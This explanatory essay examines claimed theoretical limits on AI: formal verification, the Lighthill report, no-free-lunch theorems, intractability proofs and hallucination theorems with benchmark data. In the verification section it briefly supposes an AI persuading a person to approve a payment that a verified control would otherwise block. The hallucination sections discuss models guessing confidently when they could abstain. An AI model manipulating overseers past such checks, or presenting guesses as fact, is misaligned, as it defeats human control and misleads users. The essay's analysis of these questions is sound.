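Verification works by reasoning about all possible inputs at once instead of trying each one. Suppose a program fills 100 boxes in memory using a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one each time, and stops the loop when it reaches 100. The program writes only to boxes 0 to 99, so it never writes outside the space set aside for it, whatever the boxes contain. Proofs about real programs combine huge numbers of steps like this one.

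Formal verification used to take a great deal of labor. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would make such work routine. A language model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because a small, trusted proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

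The forecast held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for crashes by running programs on vast numbers of automatically generated inputs. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and some of the code needed fixing before the proof could succeed. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

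EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and a Linux environment. The size limit is a mild restriction, since it still allows more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs. The choice of test programs matters more, because an application may use a library in ways that the test programs don't. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

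The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that their code does what its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it won't crash. A program could be proven never to crash and still secretly send its user's passwords to a stranger.

Two other projects soon weakened some of these limits. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering everything a complete program does on an x86 processor. x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more widely used. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved properties of the unmodified software library behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. These include the secrecy of the initial exchange between two users, which is much closer to what people want from Signal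 than an absence of crashes. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

Those 26,000 lines are now the weak point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing what to prove and modelling the system correctly. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in saying that this part needs experts, but their reasoning is sound, because a proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

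This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because Claude only needed to succeed on particular programs, and failing on others would not have made these proofs less valid. The work shows that verification can be useful for more than small programs that experts have designed for it. But the libraries are conventional software, not neural networks.

### What stays hard for neural networks

A rule for a file-reading library, such as "never touch memory outside the space set aside", is easy to state precisely, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. An explanation of how a lock works may help a locksmith or a burglar, and the text of the request may not show which one is asking. Fox quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that "everything is vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise.

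Developers can train another network to judge the answers, and Melo and colleagues compare their filter to classifiers that already block harmful answers from language models. But a proof would then show only that every answer passes the classifier, which can be wrong.

The second difficulty is that training produces billions of weights without recording what any of them is for. In ordinary code, a programmer puts a counter into a loop for a reason, and a proof can use that reason. The property to be proved may also be false in rare cases. If a network misbehaves on one in a million inputs, no one can prove that it always behaves well.

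Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. Many networks use units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, so the verifier can check patterns of active units instead of individual inputs. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, using a method that rules out most patterns without examining them. Language models have millions of units, and the properties people care about are much harder to specify than a safe distance between two aircraft.

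Checking an AI's output is easier than checking the AI itself. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This works even if nobody trusts the AI, because the proof checker will reject a bad proof from any source. The approach covers only work with a precise specification, such as software. Developers can also verify the conventional programs through which an AI acts. For example, they could prove that a payment program never transfers more than £500 without a person's approval, whatever the AI requests. Such a proof doesn't require defining harm or understanding the AI's weights, but it would not stop the AI from persuading the person to approve a transfer.

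## Arguments that general intelligence is too hard to compute or learn

Rice's theorem is about questions that no program can answer in every case. Some critics of AI accept that a program could in principle match human intelligence, but argue that finding or running it would take impossibly long. In 1973 an argument of this kind helped turn Britain's main funder of university science against AI.

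### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was receiving more applications for AI research, so its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found some promise in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He saw little case for the research between these two areas, which he labelled "Building Robots" although it included chess and general problem-solving programs.

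Lighthill wrote that, as a mathematician, he was inclined to single out "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. The number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows explosively with the number of items. A program with ten options at each step has 100,000 possible plans of five steps and 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

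The counting is correct, but the argument was not a theorem. Lighthill did not define a class of systems or a task, or prove that a program has to examine any particular share of the combinations. He knew that programs could skip most of the search by using heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, but he objected that people had to supply them. He wrote of chess programs, "The intelligence contribution is human".

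The council published several replies alongside the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that learning how to use heuristics was one of the field's main goals. He called Lighthill's doubts about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill but mentioned a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael that counts against Lighthill's argument. It applies to searches for the shortest path that use an estimate of the remaining distance. If the estimate is never too high, the search can ignore many paths and is still guaranteed to find the shortest.

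Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers and had listed their names only because he had read their work. One of them, the computer scientist John McCarthy, noted in a review of the report that it did not refer to any specific papers. Michie had a stake in the matter because Edinburgh wanted the council to buy it an American computer.

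An overview published with an online copy of the report describes "a massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme didn't begin until September 1982. There were probably other reasons for this besides the combinatorial argument. Lighthill could also point to a long list of broken promises, and even Sutherland thought that Britain had too few first-class researchers in basic AI to justify spending £1 million on it at once.

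Lighthill's forecasts covered the next 25 years, and several were good. He rightly doubted the scientists who had written to him about a possible all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He expected the best results from programs with detailed knowledge of a single problem, which describes much of the AI of the 1980s and 1990s. But he also wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques.

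Lighthill's combinatorial argument fared worse. In 1972 Terry Winograd published a program that could hold a conversation about blocks on a table. Lighthill admired it, but wrote that extending its methods to a much wider range of subjects "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". He may well have been right about those methods, but language models now converse about almost anything without searching through combinations of stored facts.

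In 1973 a funder could rightly have rejected any proposal that relied on faster computers to make blind search work. But the argument was no reason to think that machines would never learn their own heuristics, as AlphaZero later did for chess.

### What the travelling salesman problem shows about hardness

The travelling salesman problem shows that programs can get far despite a combinatorial explosion. The news report *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* states that trying every order of thirty cities would take 8.4 quadrillion years, and that a quantum search method could cut this to six months.

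An ordinary computer can do far better than either with a 1962 method by Michael Held and Richard Karp. The best way to finish a trip depends only on where the salesman is and which cities remain, not on the order of the cities already visited, so the program can keep only the shortest way of reaching each such situation. For n cities this takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. At the speed implied by the news report's figures, thirty cities take about 16 minutes, though the method needs a lot of memory.

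This method always finds the shortest route, but its running time still grows exponentially, and sixty cities would take about 130,000 years. Programs can handle more cities by using bounds. Suppose a program has found a route of 1,000 km and can prove that every route starting London–Leeds–Dover is at least 1,050 km long. It can then discard all of those routes at once, about 10²⁸ of them if there are thirty cities. In 2006, a team including David Applegate and William Cook used much more sophisticated bounds to find the shortest route through 85,900 points from a computer chip design and prove that it was the shortest.

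None of this contradicts the theory, because P ≠ NP would rule out only a method that is fast for every possible set of cities. It would not imply that the problem is hard for thirty cities or for the maps that delivery firms use, or that it is hard to find a route that is nearly the shortest. According to the news report, such firms take seconds to plan routes for thousands of lorries, and the routes are only slightly worse than ideal. A general intelligence would have to plan well too, but people manage without provably perfect plans, and there is no obvious reason a machine would need them.

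### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready published a no-free-lunch theorem about search in 1997, and Wolpert had already proved similar results about learning. Roughly, these theorems imply that all methods, including random guessing, perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible worlds. A learner opens boxes A and B and has to predict what is in C. One learner always guesses that C is the same as B, and another always guesses the opposite.

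| Contents of A, B, C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight worlds, and no rule can do better, because whatever the learner sees in A and B, exactly two worlds remain possible, one with a 0 in C and one with a 1. The same reasoning applies to search. In four worlds, someone looking for a 1 will find it in the first box they open, in six within two boxes, and in seven within three. This holds for any order of opening the boxes, even if they use what they have seen to choose the next one.

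The result depends on counting every world equally. Suppose the contents change at most once along the row, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. "Same as B" is then right in four of the six remaining worlds and "opposite of B" in two, so even this very mild regularity makes one learner twice as accurate as the other.

In larger cases, almost all possible worlds are noise. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every 20-bit string is a table with 1,048,576 entries. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁹ of these tables has a description at least 1,000 bits shorter than the full list of its entries. Nobody could learn the others without looking up every entry, so an average over all tables is very weak evidence about worlds where learning is possible.

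François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used the "no free lunch" theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself until it far surpasses people. He argued that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so intelligence is always specialised and general intelligence does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the real world is highly ordered and that nobody needs a machine that works in every conceivable world. This reply is convincing, because the theorem applies to people and chimpanzees as much as to machines, yet people are much better than chimpanzees at a very wide range of tasks. Chollet also had other arguments that do not rely on the theorem, for example that intelligence depends on its surroundings.

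LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar dispute in December 2025. LeCun had said that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but said that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

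LeCun answered with a calculation based on the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions that sort what the eye sees into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) configurations, so it can represent only a minuscule fraction of those functions. This is correct, but the same is true of any physical system, and nearly all the functions a brain cannot represent are noise. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. The calculation is a good reason not to use "general" to mean "able to do everything", but it does not identify any useful task that machines will be unable to learn.

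A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others, such as "same as B." *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, which researchers believe learn so well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A theorem that averages over all possible worlds cannot show whether some inductive bias suits everything people do, because that depends on what the actual world is like.

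### A proof about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but say they have formally proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades would be a "decoy".

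They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b, drawn from a distribution D. For each situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B is human-like. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

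The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like, and |Bₛ|/|B| is the same probability for a random guess. If ten out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in n, the size of the situations. Dr Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability that meets the same condition.

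The proof relies on a result from 2022 by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara about a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides samples of pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Telling which is the case sounds easy, but Hirahara's result makes it intractable, under standard assumptions similar to P ≠ NP. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

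1. Suppose that a learning method M solves Dr Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably have found one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, M cannot have found one. The test score therefore reveals which case it is.
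5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, so M does not exist.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, the rules of chess forbid most of the moves a player could otherwise make. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still be useless on these samples. The proof works only if M has to succeed "regardless of the distribution", as the appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' paper requires. Under that requirement, the proof shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

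Guerzhoy also points out that one could replace human-like intelligence in the proof with the recognition of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same mathematics would then imply that no machine can learn to recognize those objects, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

This objection seems decisive against the claim that mathematics has ruled out human-like AI. A possible defence, based on the paper's own account of human intelligence, is that people can take in arbitrary beliefs and solve arbitrary new problems, so their behaviour might include patterns as hard to learn as any. For example, people can carry out an encryption procedure with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If the data include people's written working, learning may become much easier, as it does when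 a language model uses chain of thought. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, so a system that failed to predict it could still be human-like.

Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. The low standard in their definition makes this extension awkward, because language models predict the next token in human text far better than chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess is right once in 100,000 times. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that their theorem concerns situations that grow without limit, so success at one size does not refute it. But for the same reason, the theorem cannot be used to predict how well any actual system will do at the sizes that matter to its users.

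They predict that AI systems will look human-like in casual tests and fail in rigorous ones. Careful tests have indeed exposed many differences between AI systems and people. But they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", which makes it hard to say what result would count against their prediction.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, and P ≠ NP, their existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy suggests that someone who believes in the intractability should perhaps doubt P ≠ NP, but doubting the intractability seems simpler. Evolution had billions of years, so the argument does not show that engineers can do the same quickly.

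The publicity left out the condition about arbitrary distributions. In 2024 Radboud University, where van Rooij works, announced "new proof" that big technology companies' claims about AI soon surpassing the human brain were overblown and unlikely ever to come true. In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest again cited the theorem as showing that AI systems cannot realistically scale up to human cognition in the foreseeable future. The university's press release for that article quotes van Rooij's advice that researchers "can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code", which may be good advice but does not depend on the theorem.

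The paper argues more convincingly against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Nobody has proved that any training method will produce it, so a policymaker in 2024 could rightly have refused to treat it as certain. But the theorem gave no reason to treat it as impossible or to delay preparing for it.

### What would make a hardness result bear on real training

Cryptography shows what a more relevant hardness result could look like. A good cipher should make nearly every message hard to read without the key, so its designers need a problem that is hard in typical cases and at a specific size. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years. A much more intelligent attacker gains little unless it finds a flaw in the cipher or another way to get the key. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence"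 is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational hardness is a more reliable basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do.

Computational limits are compatible with very capable AI. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, observed that AI and other advances in computing were bringing most of the benefits people would expect if P = NP, while codes remained unbreakable. Most of the useful problems have structure that a program can exploit, and cryptographers choose problems that don't.

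Another hardness result about parity applies to methods close to the way engineers train neural networks. Suppose that the correct answer is the parity of a secret subset of 100 input bits. A learner that guesses the subset with only one bit missing is right on exactly half of all inputs, no better than random guessing. A method that improves by small steps therefore gets no sign that it is close. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that methods which learn only from approximate averages over the data need exponentially many such averages to find the subset. Ordinary gradient training is roughly a method of this kind.

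This theorem specifies the learning method and the data, and it holds for a typical secret subset as well as the worst one. Even so, machines can learn parity by another method. If the examples contain no errors, a program can treat them as simultaneous equations and usually find the subset from little more than 100 of them. Showing the learner the running parity after each bit would also help.

A proof that human-level AI is out of reach would have to do for human behaviour what Kearns did for secret parities. It would need a mathematical description of the data that is accurate enough to rule out arbitrary distributions, and it would have to cover the inductive biases of the systems engineers actually train. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments about language models, including LeCun's argument that they lack a model of the world, amount to claiming that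 they cannot learn something from a feasible amount of data. A useful theorem would therefore have to quantify the data required, so that people could compare it with the data and computing power developers have. The proof should also fail when someone substitutes ImageNet for human behaviour, because machines have already learned ImageNet, and a proof that they cannot must contain a mistake or a false premise.

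## The claim that language models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In August 2023, before any of the theorems discussed here were published, O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’* the view that the problem "isn't fixable". Several later papers have "must", "inevitable" or "impossibility" in their titles. They define hallucination differently, and most of them imply nothing about how often a model will make things up.

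### A truth designed to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a "ground truth function" that gives exactly one correct output for every input. They define a model as hallucinating with respect to this function if it still gets at least one input wrong however many examples it has trained on. They prove that for any model, some computable function makes it hallucinate. Their proof, like Turing's about the halting problem, constructs a case that contradicts the system. The correct output for the first input is anything other than what the untrained model outputs, the correct output for the second is anything other than what the model outputs after one training example, and so on. The model is therefore wrong about at least one input at every stage of training, and a small change to the function makes it wrong about infinitely many.

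The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. If the correct answer to any sum is defined as one more than the calculator displays, the calculator is always wrong, but that doesn't make it faulty. Xu and colleagues apply their result to actual models on the grounds that their formal world "is a part of the real world". This premise is weak because the proof does not show that the facts people ask about include a function defined to differ from the model's answers.

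The definition is also broader than the usual one. Taken literally, it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function has some other answer, although Xu and colleagues later write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that get information from a database or a search engine, as many chatbots now do.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that without external aids, such as a knowledge base or human control, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". That may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which applies equally to the software in an aircraft's autopilot.

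A language model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in practice, for example if all its errors are on questions longer than anyone would type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the inevitability proofs but shows that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination negligible.

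### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives an error rate for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the post-training that turns them into assistants. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from a rule.

The model also has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, statements that a calibrated model produces with a given probability appear in real text about that often. Training a model to predict text well tends to make it calibrated.

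Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of these are the only mention of that person's birthday.

1. Remove one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining data contain nothing about that person's birthday.
2. The next birthday statement in fresh text is in much the same position as the one removed. So about 20% of fresh statements will give birthdays that the model has never seen. Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.
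3. A calibrated model imitates fresh text, so about 20% of its own birthday statements will also be about birthdays it has never seen.
4. It can only guess those dates, and 364 out of 365 possible dates are wrong. Almost 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this theorem to models that answer questions and are allowed to abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

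error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the birthday example, s = 0.20, w = 364 and N = 100 million, so the error rate is at least about 0.18 − δ. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 0.201, so the lower bound is fairly tight.

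A model can avoid the floor on hallucination if it is poorly calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it has not seen is badly calibrated in this sense, because the kind of text it learned from does state such birthdays. Its δ is about 0.2, which is enough to remove the floor. Although their title suggests otherwise, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

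"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" also finds no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear many times in its training data, or facts that follow a rule, as in arithmetic. The theorem therefore does not cover some of the most notorious hallucinations. The paper mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited made-up cases. Real court cases usually appear in many documents, so the theorem probably does not explain that failure.

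This framework also defines hallucination unusually. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it does not define truth apart from the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. This definition hardly changes the result for guessed birthdays, because they are nearly always false.

### Why generating truth is at least as hard as judging it

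Kalai and colleagues' more general theorem compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from real text and half are picked at random from E possible errors. Any language model can be used to take this test, by counting a statement as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E. If there are V valid statements in all, then

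error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − V/E − δ.

There are two kinds of misjudgement to consider:

- An error judged valid: each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces this one with a probability above 1/E. It is therefore at least twice as common in the model's own writing as in the test.
- A valid statement judged to be an error: the model gives this statement a probability of at most 1/E. If the model is calibrated, all its low-probability statements together must still be about as common as they are in real text. The valid ones can account for at most V/E of that, so errors have to make up the rest.

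When V/E and δ are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the test must therefore get about 20% of its own statements wrong.

The theorem makes it possible to predict which errors will persist. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but they should keep making errors about birthdays, which follow none. Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task, and a better model can remove them. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, went through the letters one by one and correctly counted one D.

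All this is about base models. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. Such a system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. This example refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but few people would want to use it.

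### What the headlines reported

On 5 September 2025, OpenAI published *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper. It lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Twelve days later, Çelebi (2025) reported the opposite in *OpenAI research proves LLM hallucinations mathematically inevitable, proposes costly fix*.

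The misreading then spread to more careful institutions. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* states that "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable", citing the paper and a news article whose headline says OpenAI admitted this. The guide adds that hallucinations may become rarer and advises readers to check facts, which is sensible whether or not hallucinations are inevitable.

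An article from the business school IMD calls hallucination "a Gödelian inevitability" unless the system says "I don't know". If a system can avoid hallucinating by saying that, hallucination is not inevitable. Gödel's theorem is also irrelevant to the article's example of an invented financial figure, since someone could usually find the real figure in a company's accounts.

The headlines had some basis. The paper proves that calibrated base models make errors, and OpenAI's summary says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But when a model cannot answer a question, it can decline to answer instead of making something up.

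### A conflict between four ideals

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to influence the answer. Karpowicz wants the answer to have four properties: it reports the components' knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence beyond what they supplied, includes a contribution from every relevant component, and is the best answer their knowledge allows. The main theorem is that these properties cannot all hold when the components compete over a fact they share.

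A second theorem covers components that give probabilities, and applies when they give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. Suppose one component gave that word a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1. A standard penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is 0.11 for the first component and 2.30 for the second, or 1.20 on average. Averaging the two forecasts gives a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. Karpowicz treats this kind of gap between the penalties, which is zero when the components agree, as confidence that the components did not supply.

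Calling this hallucination overstates the result. Combining forecasts often makes them more accurate, which is why weather forecasters do it. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorems establish excess confidence, not falsehood, and are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". A third theorem, about the transformer, shows a gap even without disagreement, but the size of the gap depends on how one divides the model into components.

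The conflict is mild in Karpowicz's own example. Someone asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model's only relevant information is that they were discussing a trade agreement. It could answer with that fact and add that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that this answer may seem "irritating and unsatisfying", but most users would probably accept that to avoid an invented treaty.

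### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess when they could abstain because of the tests that developers compete on. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

Their remedy is to take points off for errors and tell the model how many. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. For t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. The expected score for answering depends on how likely the answer is to be right:

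| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4. A model that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0, though neither model was told about a penalty.

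### What abstaining costs

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers are lost when a model abstains to avoid errors. They had a model answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The published scores imply that for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the total, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%.

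With Gemini 3 Pro, users lost 10 correct answers for every 19 wrong ones they avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. It would be for someone checking the capacity of a lift, but perhaps not for someone collecting ideas to verify later. The method also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

Better judgement about when to abstain would help, and the models had plenty of room to improve. When the instructions set a penalty of 3 or 9 for each error, all four models in the experiment would have scored higher by always abstaining.

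### Rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining when it could not answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

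These are all language models, so Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to each of them, apart from any outside information they use. The theorem shows that errors exist but not how common they are, so it is compatible with rates of both 4% and 59%.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. In earlier figures relayed by the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies to the remaining 43% of questions, so wrong answers were 37% of the total, or about 0.65 for every correct one. The blog instead divided 86 by 57 and reported about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every correct one.

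A low hallucination rate doesn't show much by itself, since a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. But Gemini 4 Carbon had the best AA-Omniscience score of any model when it came out, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess fairly rarely. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, but guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

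The contrast between Google and OpenAI also weakens the argument that tests are to blame. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming public tests is convenient for a company that chooses its own training methods. Google faced the same tests and got the rate down to 4%, while OpenAI's best model was still at 59% fourteen months after the paper. Tests may encourage guessing, but developers evidently have a lot of control over how much their models guess.

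Someone writing rules for AI in 2025 had good reason to assume that general-purpose models would keep making some false statements, and to require checks where such errors could do serious harm. The theorems were no reason to excuse a developer whose model guessed far more often than competing models.

### What would show a floor that matters

Errors on easy questions may be better evidence of a practical limit than errors on obscure ones. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. A model that usually answers an easy question correctly is unlikely to get it wrong for lack of knowledge, and abstaining on easy questions would make the model much less useful.

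This standard is very strict, however. If a test asked every question 100 times, a model that made one random error in about 1,250 answers would answer only about 92% of the questions correctly all 100 times. One result also cannot show whether the next model will do better.

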